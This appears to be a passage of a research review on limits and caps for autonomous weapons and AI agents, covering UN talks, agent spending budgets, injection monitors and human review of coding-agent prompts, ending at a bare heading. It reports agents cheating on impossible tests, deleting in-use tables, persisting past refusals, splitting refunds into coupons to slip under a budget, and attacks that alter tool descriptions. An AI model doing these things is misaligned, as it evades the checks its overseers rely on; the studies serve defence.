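The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, has recommended since 2021 that states limit how long, over what area and on what scale an autonomous weapon may operate. These limits are meant to keep human judgement connected to each specific attack. A commander who approves a one-hour search of an empty valley can foresee the consequences much better than one who approves a week-long search of a whole province.

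Limits on time and area restrict the number of attacks only indirectly. If a weapon encounters one apparent target per hour in every five square kilometres, it will encounter about two when searching ten square kilometres for an hour. Doubling both the area and the time raises that to about eight. If apparent targets are ten times as common as the commander expected, the weapon will encounter about twenty on the original mission. A limit on the number of attacks holds even when the commander has misjudged how many apparent targets the area contains.

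The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is a working draft, dated 18 December 2025, by a group of government experts at the United Nations talks in Geneva under a treaty on conventional weapons. It covers lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The draft stated that countries should keep the effects of these weapons predictable and controllable, including by restricting the types of target, duration, geographical area and "the number of engagements that LAWS can undertake autonomously".

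Other clauses in the draft included further elements of a cap. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, which would presumably stop it from raising its own limit. People should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. However, the draft set no numerical limit, did not require the weapon to stop on reaching one, and did not specify who could let it continue. It also listed these measures only as things states "should" do, whereas its ban on weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war was absolute.

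The experts then changed the draft and adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week, records the group's chair saying that the report still specified how people should exercise control. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Neither account shows whether the limit on the number of engagements survived. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the text was not yet public when the group announced its agreement.

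Even so, support for using the group's text as a basis for negotiations grew from 42 countries in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, as Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) documents. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final report did not fully reflect the progress made but was a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

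### The objections to fixed limits

Russia opposes any new restrictions. In the United Nations transcript, its delegate argues that the existing laws of war already apply fully to autonomous weapons, that such weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. The United States prefers voluntary norms, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Most participating governments reply that the existing laws were not designed for automated targeting decisions.

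Another argument against writing one number into a treaty is that the right limit depends on the mission. Suppose a ship's automatic defences may engage ten incoming missiles before they must stop for re-authorisation. If fifteen arrive within a minute, the crew may have no time to respond, and the last five could get through. The same limit would be far too high for a weapon searching for vehicles near a town. This supports letting commanders set the number for each mission, as Sahoo proposes, but it does not justify letting them set no limit at all. A treaty could require a limit and let the commander choose its size, much as European trading law lets each firm set its own throttle.

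The treaty's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a stronger text. At their conference in November 2026, a clear majority initially backed negotiating a binding agreement by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording was weakened during the last night. By about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and an hour and a half later both had been removed.

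The conference instead gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. Jurist reports that they will decide only at the end whether to recommend a binding agreement. The conference's Swiss president defended this as a significant step forward. The Red Cross regretted that the experts had no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". A binding international limit on the number of autonomous attacks is therefore unlikely before 2029.

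### Duties on paper and effects in practice

Legal texts and proposals are good evidence of what firms must do and what governments or researchers intend, but they cannot establish whether a limit prevents harm. The trading regulation was already in force when the Nordic markets crashed in 2022, but that does not prove that throttles fail, since a single oversized order can also move a market without triggering a throttle.

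Trading firms may hold some of the missing evidence, because ESMA expects them to record how often each control is triggered and to use the figures when they revise their limits. If the figures showed many throttle halts, that could mean either that the throttle had caught many faults or that the firm had set it too low. To find out which, someone would have to examine each halt and estimate what the system would have done next.

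## Simulations and benchmark tests with AI agents

A researcher can simulate the same system with and without a limit and compare the losses, which a trading firm cannot do with a real halt. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler did this with their example of a firm that tolerates $250,000 of exposure in a day and has fifty purchasing agents, each limited to $50,000 per order.

The simulated day has 1,000 steps. At an ordinary step, each agent has a 0.05 percent chance of proposing a purchase. Once a day, a price alert raises that chance to 5 percent for 50 steps. The fleet should therefore propose about 125 purchases during the alert and about 24 in the rest of the day. A typical purchase is worth $15,000. On average, the firm can recover three-quarters of what it spends, and the rest counts as a loss.

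With only the individual limits in place, the fleet exceeded the firm's tolerance in all 300 runs. The average loss was 2.4 times the tolerance, or about $600,000. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler then gave the fleet a shared budget of $250,000. The system deducts a charge from this budget before each purchase and refuses any purchase whose charge exceeds what remains. In 300 runs with the shared budget, the loss never exceeded the tolerance, and it averaged 0.48 times the tolerance, or $120,000. The average was this far below the tolerance because the system charges 52 cents for each dollar spent, enough to cover the loss on 95 percent of purchases, while the average loss is only 25 cents per dollar.

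Every run included an alert, so the result cannot be used to estimate how often a firm would face such a day. Routine purchases typically used about 85 percent of the shared budget. On a day without an alert, the individual limits would usually have been enough.

The gap between individual limits and a shared budget grew with the number of agents. Under individual limits, the loss reached 9.7 times the tolerance with 200 agents and 48 times with 1,000. Under the shared budget, it stayed near 0.48 times the tolerance at every fleet size. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler kept the tolerance at $250,000 as they added agents, and the loss per agent under individual limits stayed at about $12,000. A firm whose tolerance grew in proportion to its fleet would therefore lose about 2.4 times its tolerance at any size. The figure of 48 applies to a firm that adds agents but cannot bear larger losses.

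They also tested a circuit breaker, which halts the whole fleet once the observed loss reaches the tolerance. When the breaker received loss data instantly, the final loss was 1.03 times the tolerance, because the purchase that triggered the halt had already gone through. When the data arrived 50 steps late, the final loss was 2.2 times the tolerance, little better than with no breaker. The delay was as long as the alert, so most of the buying was over before the breaker could halt the fleet, a weakness that error budgets share.

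### What the shared budget costs

The shared budget allowed all the routine purchases before the alert but only 14 percent of the purchases during it. Some of the refused orders may have been justified, since the price rise gave every agent a sound reason to buy. The alert also used up the budget, so even routine purchases stopped until the next window.

Halving the budget had little effect on routine work, 93 percent of which still went ahead. Doubling it allowed more purchases during the alert, but the loss then exceeded the tolerance in up to a third of runs.

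Paced re-authorisation recovered most of the work lost after the alert. A separate authority could approve up to 50 extra purchases in each window, which brought activity after the alert back to 93 percent and added $75,000 of recorded exposure. The simulation models this authority only as a quota of approvals. A person who spent five minutes on each approval would need more than four hours for 50. The result therefore roughly indicates how many approvals a fleet might need, but not whether a reviewer could make them carefully.

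Dividing the budget also helped. When one group of agents misbehaved and used up the shared budget, another group completed only 48 percent of its work. Limiting the first group to 60 percent of the budget raised the second group's completion rate to 89 percent.

Resets were a weak point. An attacker who spread a campaign over three windows got 72 percent of it through.

### When the charges are wrong

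The shared budget protects the firm only if the charges are high enough. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler deliberately set the charges wrong, with the following results.

| Test | Runs in which the loss exceeded the tolerance |
|---|---|
| Correct charges | 0% |
| Charges half as high as they should be | 32% |
| Agents' final transfers labelled as refundable | 77% |
| Alert also cuts recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
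| The same, with charges raised after 5 steps | 39% |

In the fourth test, a shared cause makes all the purchases go wrong together, as when every supplier refuses cancellations during a shortage. Each dollar spent then loses 75 cents on average, while the budget still deducts only 52 cents. Raising the charges during the alert helps only if the system detects the change almost at once. Detecting it ten steps late is no better than never detecting it.

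In all these cases the account appeared to be within its limit, so an operator who watched only the account would have seen nothing wrong. Charges that are too high cause a more visible problem, since at four times the correct level only 5 percent of the proposed spending went ahead. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler therefore recommend erring on the high side.

Recorded runs from two public benchmarks, 38,452 in total, were examined to check whether agents act together. In one benchmark, agents working on different tasks came across the same planted instruction, and on average 84 percent of them took the same outside action. This supports the assumption of shared triggers, but not any particular size of loss, because the recovery rates in the simulation are assumptions and the benchmark agents were not spending a firm's money.

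An agent can also exploit a charge that is correct for each action but wrong for several actions together. *Insuring Every Action* describes Chen's test of working software that charges an agent for risk in advance. The software refused a $500 refund because the charge of 675 units exceeded the budget of 500. But it treated coupons of up to $50 as pre-approved and charged nothing for them, so an agent could give away the same $500 as ten coupons.

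Chen first tried adding up all payments to the same customer and charging 1.5 units for every dollar above $50. The charge for ten coupons was then 675 units, the same as for the refund. But an agent that paid them one at a time could still issue seven, worth $350, before the next charge exceeded the budget. Chen therefore also made the software calculate the charge for the whole set before it paid the first coupon.

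A second gap let an agent delete a database table by sending the command through a general-purpose tool. The software classified the command as an ordinary outside message, so it counted 230 units instead of 1,000 and allowed the deletion. Chen closed this gap by making the software translate such commands before assigning units to them. The repairs worked in Chen's tests, but these covered only the tricks Chen had thought of.

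### Budgets and the most expensive action

A suitable budget depends heavily on the work. *Insuring Every Action* measures the budget needed to let through half of an agent's activity, giving more weight to more serious actions. That budget was 289 units for customer refunds, 576 for online retail, 1,014 for airline bookings and 6,457 for database maintenance, a 22-fold range. An operator who copied a budget from one of these jobs to another could stop nearly all the work or almost none of it.

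In the database test, Chen recorded 360 runs by three language models without any limit, then replayed the proposed actions under different budgets.

| Budget | Average loss per run | Runs with a destructive action |
|---|---|---|
| 5,250 | $0 | 0% |
| 6,250 | $227 | 0% |
| 6,500 | $947 | 53% |
| 8,000 | $948 | 53% |

Without any limit, the average loss was about $1,075. Raising the budget by 4 percent, from 6,250 to 6,500, therefore removed most of the protection. Deleting a table uses about 6,400 units, so any larger budget has room for one deletion. A total budget cannot prevent a single disastrous action that fits within it, so the operator would need a separate limit for the worst actions, as with weapons releases.

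Because a replay uses recorded proposals, it cannot show how an agent would respond to a refusal. Chen also ran the three models live on two database tasks. With a budget of 500, none of the 30 runs caused a loss, as expected, because every harmful action would have exceeded the budget. With a budget of 6,500, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-mini deleted an in-use table in all five of their runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in only two of five because it never proposed the deletion in the other three.

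### What happens at the limit

Two other 2026 designs handle the limit differently. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for agents that might read hostile instructions in web pages or files. In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, Alhazmi (2026) gives a language model a limited number of decisions in a simulated chemical plant.

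| Design | What it limits | At the limit | How the allowance returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammadi and Bindschaedler | Expected loss from a whole fleet | Refuses the purchase | In the next window, or through separate approvals |
| *Insuring Every Action* | Priced risk within one account | Substitutes a safer action or asks a person | It does not return during the run |
| Du and colleagues | Tool calls, changes and text processed in one task | Asks the agent to reconsider | The threshold rises by half automatically |
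| Alhazmi | The model's decisions in 48 hours | Leaves the plant to its ordinary controllers | It does not return during the run |

None of these designs requires that a person accept an explanation of past decisions before the allowance is renewed, so none tests an explanation budget.

An agent may keep trying after a refusal. In Chen's live test, the models proposed an average of 1.0 to 2.4 more chargeable actions after the first refusal. GPT-5.4-mini was the most persistent model on one task and the least persistent on the other, so a single test would not have shown whether a model is persistent in general. When Chen had the software refer refused deletions to a person, each run produced an average of 1.8 to 3.0 requests, so an operator who planned for one review per run would have too few reviewers.

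### A threshold that rises after each warning

Du and colleagues set their thresholds from past runs in which nobody attacked the agent. The monitor intervenes when an agent makes more tool calls or changes, or processes more text, than 95 percent of those runs did. About one harmless run in twenty will therefore exceed any given threshold.

When an agent crosses a threshold, the monitor holds its next action, prompts it to reconsider, and raises the threshold by half. A threshold of 20 tool calls rises to 30, then 45, and reaches about 152 after five interventions. These thresholds never force the agent to stop, so they work as warnings rather than a cap. The monitor also enforces fixed limits taken from the user's request, such as at most three emails. These are closer to caps, although the agent can continue with other actions after reaching one.

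Du and colleagues added the controls one at a time on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks with hostile instructions hidden in the material.

| Controls in place | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| Limits on single actions | 22.4% | 59.4% |
| Plus fixed totals | 9.1% | 63.0% |
| Plus a list of allowed tools | 5.9% | 63.6% |
| Plus rising thresholds | 1.4% | 57.3% |

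The fixed totals reduced successful attacks by 13 percentage points and the rising thresholds by 4.5, although the thresholds were applied last and could stop only attacks that the other controls had missed. The thresholds also reduced the share of tasks completed, and on a set of telecommunications tasks they did not reduce successful attacks. The level of the thresholds made little difference. Between 1.0 and 1.4 percent of attacks on AgentDyn succeeded whether the thresholds were set at the 80th percentile of past runs, the 95th percentile, or the highest value recorded.

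A request to reconsider may work well here because a planted instruction has misled the agent. In Du and colleagues' example, the agent drops the planted task and returns to the user's. The monitor also helped when there was no attack. When a requested web page was missing, agents without the monitor went on to do things such as probe pages nobody had asked for, and 83.3 percent of their runs were unsafe, compared with none of the runs with the monitor.

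The protection was weaker against attackers who had studied the system. On the telecommunications tasks, 6.4 percent of standard attacks succeeded, but an automated search for better attacks raised the success rate to 15.7 percent. Most of the successful attacks altered the descriptions of the agent's tools, and a check that restored the originals cut the rate to 1.2 percent.

### Twelve decisions in a chemical plant

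Alhazmi used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated plant engineers have long used to test control systems. Ordinary controllers adjust its valves every 36 seconds. A language model supervises them, reviewing the plant at each new alarm and otherwise every two hours. It may change the controllers' targets, switch on prepared control loops, run approved procedures, do nothing or order a controlled shutdown. It may make at most 12 such decisions in a 48-hour run.

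The main model made 468 decisions in 39 runs, exactly 12 per run, so it used its full allowance every time. With a review at least every two hours, the allowance would run out by about hour 24, and the ordinary controllers would run the plant alone for the second half of the run. Alhazmi tested no other limit, so the results do not show whether 12 was too many or too few.

The plant kept running in 153 of 156 runs across four versions of the supervisor. A basic set of conventional controllers, with no supervisor, failed in 15 of 39 runs. But a full set of conventional controllers never failed and produced more than any of the language models. A simple supervisor that followed written rules also never failed.

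All three failures happened within the first 22 hours, while the model could still act. In one, the plant would have recovered from a disturbance by itself, but the model GLM-5.2 made five changes in less than six hours, and one of the vessels drained until the emergency system tripped. The five changes were well within its allowance. A separate checker had approved them because it simulated each change separately and only six hours ahead, while their combined effect took longer to build up.

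No model ordered a shutdown, even in the three runs that ended in an emergency trip. The models intervened in 40 of the 60 runs where the right choice was to do nothing, although only one of those interventions caused a trip. But in a small pilot with one model, a rule designed to block needless interventions reduced the share of time the system ran without handing over to an operator from 100 to 41 percent.

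These results probably overstate how well the supervisor would perform in a real plant, where the model and the checker would have to estimate the plant's state and the disturbance affecting it from imperfect measurements. In the tests, both could use a perfect simulation that included the exact state and disturbance.

### Whether agents stop on impossible tasks

An agent that stops by itself when it cannot do a task within its rules will rarely need to be stopped from outside. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) checks for this behaviour by altering programming tasks so that the automatic tests contradict the written instructions. In one example, the instructions call for a function that recognises prime numbers, but a test requires it to reject 7. An agent can pass only by breaking the instructions, so every pass counts as cheating.

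On one set of altered tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 cheated 54 percent of the time. It had already been instructed to stop and explain if it found a faulty test, but the software running it kept returning failed attempts and prompting it to try again. Zhong and colleagues then let agents submit a message that flagged the task for a person and ended the run immediately. GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 9 percent, and the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49 to 12 percent. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. All three models date from 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

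The comparison suggests that an instruction to stop works much better when the agent has a way to stop. The stopping mechanism must also be functional. Bouke cites a cybersecurity evaluation in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but a misconfiguration had disabled the command, and the model tried to give up seven more times.

Zhong and colleagues did not record flags as a separate outcome. As Bouke points out, some of the improvement may have come from agents becoming less willing to cheat once they had the option to flag, whether or not they used it.

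In the same study, allowing several submissions instead of one raised the cheating rate from 33 to 38 percent and the success rate on the unaltered tasks from 80 to 83 percent, averaged over all the models. A cap of one attempt would therefore have prevented some cheating while slightly reducing useful work. The agents also received feedback between submissions, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole difference.

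Every task in this test was impossible, which is unlikely in ordinary work. If 100 of a company's 10,000 tasks were impossible, then at GPT-5's rates the option to flag tasks would reduce the number the agent cheated on from 54 to 9. But if the agent also flagged 2 percent of the possible tasks, reviewers would receive 198 needless flags, about twice the number of useful ones. Zhong and colleagues report that the option reduced performance on the original tasks only slightly, but even that could mean many needless flags when impossible tasks are rare.

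Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, made tasks impossible by removing tools. Their method, FeasiGen, has three capable models complete a task, then removes the tools that all three used. For example, an agent asked to make a payment might have no payment tool. This produced 1,036 tasks. People checked a sample of 283 and agreed that about 94 percent of those were impossible.

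Nine models had to judge whether each task was possible before starting, and to reply with a stop signal if it was not. GPT-5.5 wrongly continued least often, on 23.5 percent of the impossible tasks, while Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, did so on 73.9 percent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed the most original tasks but wrongly continued on 54.6 percent of the impossible ones, so skill at the original tasks did not guarantee good judgement about the impossible ones. Models wrongly continued most often in long customer-service conversations, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so 99.1 percent of the time.

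Cheng and colleagues report that splitting the work between a planning agent and an acting agent cut the average rate from 54.6 to 17.5 percent. This comparison may cover only some of the nine models, because the average for all nine working alone was about 49 percent, not 54.6.

Continuing on these tasks mostly wasted computing time. An agent that tries to pay a bill without a payment tool may just fail, but it may do harm if it finds someone else's password. The study measured only whether agents continued, so a high rate does not establish a high rate of dangerous actions. The agents also judged each task at the start, while an agent in ordinary use may discover halfway through that a task is impossible.

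### When a test records a halt as a failure

An operator choosing a cap needs to know how often the cap would stop the agent before it finished its work. Most published tests do not include this information. Bouke audited 102 evaluations of AI agents published between January 2025 and September 2026 and found that 79 did not separate runs that used up their budget from runs that failed in other ways. Ten separated them fully and ten partly.

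A benchmark's failure rate alone does not show how often its turn limit stopped the agent. Suppose an agent is allowed 50 turns per task and fails 40 percent of its tasks. If it gave a wrong answer before turn 50 in every failed run, the limit never stopped it. If it ran out of turns each time, the limit stopped it in 40 percent of runs, and a larger limit might have let it finish. Only in the second case would a cap of 50 give a reviewer many stopped runs to check.

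The audit also found that only 26 evaluations recorded safe stopping as a full, separate outcome, and only 20 of those also recorded breaches of scope or instructions that way. Without both, a reader cannot tell whether an agent with few breaches was good at stopping or just finished quickly. In 90 evaluations, Bouke could not determine whether the agent knew its limit. The evaluations also used 17 different units for an attempt, from a single tool call to a minute of running time, so ten attempts in one may be very different from ten in another. None recorded everything that Bouke's competing-hazards model requires.

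The figure of 79 is approximate. It includes evaluations that did not mention the distinction, and counting partial and unclear cases would raise it to 90. A second reader checked a sample of 30 and agreed with the first only about three-quarters of the time on questions of this kind. Still, by either figure, most of the evaluations did not clearly report the distinction.

Most evaluations also did not distinguish between attempted and successful prohibited actions. Bouke cites one that did, in which an agent attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3. A cap that counted only successful actions would have counted a prohibited action in 12 percent of those runs, compared with 92 percent for a cap that counted attempts.

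## Whether people can review what the system hands back

Halting the system does little good if the person who restarts it approves whatever is waiting without checking it. Most of the recent evidence on how well people review comes from software development, where coding agents may stop dozens of times a day to ask permission to run a command.

### Claude Code's limit on blocked actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user before running most commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company made "auto mode" the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026. In this mode a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When an action is blocked, the agent usually looks for a safer route.

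According to *permission modes* in Anthropic's current documentation, auto mode pauses once the classifier has blocked an action 3 times in a row or 20 times in total, and users cannot change these limits. Claude Code then goes back to asking the user, and auto mode resumes when the user approves the prompted action. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* adds that any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks. The total lasts through the session and resets only when it reaches 20 and causes a pause.

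The limit counts only denials, so a dangerous command that the classifier mistakes for a routine one adds to neither count. The limit is also easy to reset, because one approval both runs the waiting action and restores auto mode. This gives a user who is tired of prompts a reason to approve.

Users may also learn to expect false alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account of the design, reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions in a test on 10,000 real actions. These errors tend to share a cause. Anthropic notes that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's infrastructure, as when it keeps blocking the use of a company's own storage server. If the errors were independent, three in a row would almost never happen, and a total of 20 would take about 5,000 actions.

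A program can also run Claude Code with nobody present. In the earlier design, Anthropic ended such a run when it reached either limit. Under the current rules, the blocked action does not run but the agent keeps working after reaching a limit, unless the operator has connected a tool that answers prompts. Suppose the classifier misses 11 percent of dangerous commands, and an agent tries ten different ones in a row. If the misses are independent, there is a 69 percent chance that at least one gets through. Ending the run after three consecutive blocks would reduce that to 30 percent.

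### Anthropic's test of 1,053 reviewers

Anthropic based the change of default partly on a study of how people handle permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so approving the command did no damage.

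The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. It follows that 137 were refused by both. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, so these reviewers added almost nothing as a second check.

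The same figures give reason to doubt the fallback to the user. The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked (85 percent), and Claude Code puts commands of this kind to its user after repeated blocks. An agent that persists through three refusals may therefore reach a more lenient reviewer. But a user who sees a single prompt after a long quiet period, and knows that the classifier blocked the command, might read it more carefully than these testers did. Anthropic did not test that situation.

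Anthropic was assessing its own product, and the result supports a change it wanted to make. The testers had no files of their own to protect, which may have made them careless, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic does not report how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt or how many testers saw it late. If people who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, the fall from 17 to 5 percent partly reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

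The classifier's 89 percent applies to clearly dangerous commands. It did worse on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than an Anthropic employee wanted, missing 17 percent, or about nine, according to Anthropic's earlier account. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

Records of ordinary use are consistent with the study but harder to interpret. Anthropic found that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, which would be reasonable if nearly all the commands were safe. Among sessions that its safety system flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so other differences between the groups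 could explain part of the gap.

### Whether fewer prompts lead to better decisions

Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. Some of these users had accepted the risk of automatic approval because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

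If reviewers make mistakes mainly because they are tired, asking them less often should help. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tested this with a simulated reviewer and 125 actions by coding agents, many of them chosen to be hard to judge. In one version, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. After that, the chance of catching one falls by 2 percentage points with each request until it reaches 20 percent. When the system sent this reviewer every action, 57 percent of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42 percent when it sent only the riskiest 64 percent of actions, even though some dangerous actions then skipped review.

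The simulation also shows how an attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. When the policy referred 88 percent of routine actions to the reviewer, adding 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40 percent chance of success. When the policy referred 26 percent, the attack did not begin to work until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions.

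Turan acknowledges that these results follow from the assumed pattern of fatigue. The most important assumption is that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake. Anthropic's testers refused only 17 percent of dangerous commands even early in a session. If rest only raises a reviewer's refusal rate from 5 to 17 percent, about five in six dangerous commands still get through.

An independent experiment tested the effect of showing people fewer prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

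One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that a model had flagged for human review, including all seven unrequested ones. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

| Design | People | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when prompted |
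|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 34 | 18 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Model selects the prompts | 44 | 10 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Person's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

Selecting the prompts did not improve the decisions. The second group spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 in the first, but blocked slightly fewer unrequested actions, a difference small enough to be chance. The third group did clearly worse than the first, by about 20 percentage points after statistical adjustment, although Yan added some of its members later without random assignment. People in all three groups reported a strong sense of control.

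The simulated day took only a few minutes and had no real consequences, so it could not measure the fatigue that builds up over hours. Some participants may also have welcomed the extra help. When the assistant proposed to call the airport and confirm the flight, which nobody had asked it to do, 88 percent of the first group approved. Still, the experiment shows that, over a short period, people who saw fewer and better-chosen prompts were no better at keeping an agent to its task.

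### Taking over after things have gone well

When a system halts, a reviewer who has seen no trouble for hours must start paying attention again. Hawkins and colleagues' figure of about 35 seconds for a driver to steer steadily concerns physical control, but reviewing an agent's work also requires the person to suspect the right problem.

In an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each completed six tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it had an error that made the automatic tests fail, with a comment pointing out the problem. In the last two, it had an error that the tests did not catch, and the programmers knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

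They corrected the hidden error in 28 of 71 cases (39 percent). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Relying on tests appears to be common, since *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) also found that developers treated test results as a guarantee that code was correct.

An obvious failure seemed to sharpen the programmers' attention, but only briefly. They corrected 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after a visible one, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the drop is real, a halt might make someone review the next few decisions carefully, but the effect would fade once the system was working normally again.

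Reviews that caught the error also took longer, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 for those that missed it. Dissanayake and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra time helped people find the error or whether finding it gave them more to do. Still, an operator who plans staffing around the average length of unsuccessful reviews would overestimate reviewers' availability.

Programmers corrected 28 percent of the hidden errors in the first half of the experiment and 51 percent in the second. Between the halves, they saw how their first three solutions had turned out. Practice may account for some of the gain, because every programmer received this feedback. The result still supports telling reviewers how the decisions they approved turned out.

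Skill in Python made a detectable difference to how many hidden errors people corrected, but experience with AI agents did not. Python beginners corrected 17 percent of the errors and advanced programmers corrected 57 percent, although those groups had only six and seven people. This suggests letting someone who could do the system's work reset the cap, even if someone else operates the system more often.

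### When the reviewer disagrees with the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Its strength varies considerably by task. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI system's advice. In 67 of 560 assessments with advice, they moved their estimate across a 25 percent threshold to side with the AI. The advice corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in the other 38. Time pressure did not make such reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

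A reviewer can also be too sceptical. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public. Participants followed incorrect AI advice at rates of 9.0 percent in one sample and 3.9 percent in the other. In both samples, they rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. A reviewer who did this at a reset would keep a working system stopped, and measuring only how many bad decisions reviewers catch would miss this error.

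Making it easy to refuse may matter as much as encouraging people to be vigilant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort. Many approval prompts also make refusing harder than approving, because approving takes one keystroke while refusing means finding another way to finish the job.

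### What an explanation adds

An explanation budget assumes that an account of past decisions helps the reviewer judge them. Reviewers clearly need some information. In 31 of the reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined, the approval prompt did not tell users enough to make an informed decision. For instance, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows every command in the script. A useful account would list the files the script changed or deleted.

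But an explanation can also persuade people to accept a wrong answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which explanations could increase over-reliance on AI, but reduced it when checking the answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. A list of deleted files that the reviewer can compare with a backup meets that condition, but a paragraph on why the deletions seemed sensible does not. Fluent wording adds to the risk because it makes AI advice seem more credible, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out.

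Anthropic designed its automated reviewer, a classifier, to see the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's commentary, so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. When Anthropic tried including the commentary and the results of the commands, the classifier did worse on cases where agents went too far. A person may respond differently from a model, but the result supports using an independent record, such as AgentCity's sealed snapshot, and keeping the agent's own reasons separate.

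Some evidence suggests that explanations can improve people's decisions as well as their confidence in them. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about fairness led to fairer decisions in an experiment on parole. Treating groups more fairly is different from spotting a harmful command, so the finding does not settle whether a system's account would help someone decide whether to lift a halt.

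*Trusting the Tool* summarises experiments in which asking people to decide before they saw the AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance. The same order may also help a reviewer, who could first look at the record of what the system did, write down which decisions seem wrong, and only then read the system's explanation. None of these studies tested that procedure on a halted system.

Asking reviewers how confident they are would be a poor check on their work. In the programming experiment, confidence was almost as high after a missed error as after a corrected one. Ratings of how thoroughly people had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 out of 5 when they corrected the error and 3.49 when they missed it. Dissanayake and colleagues found that these ratings were useful for comparing one person's reviews but not for comparing different people.

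### Asking less often or staying stopped

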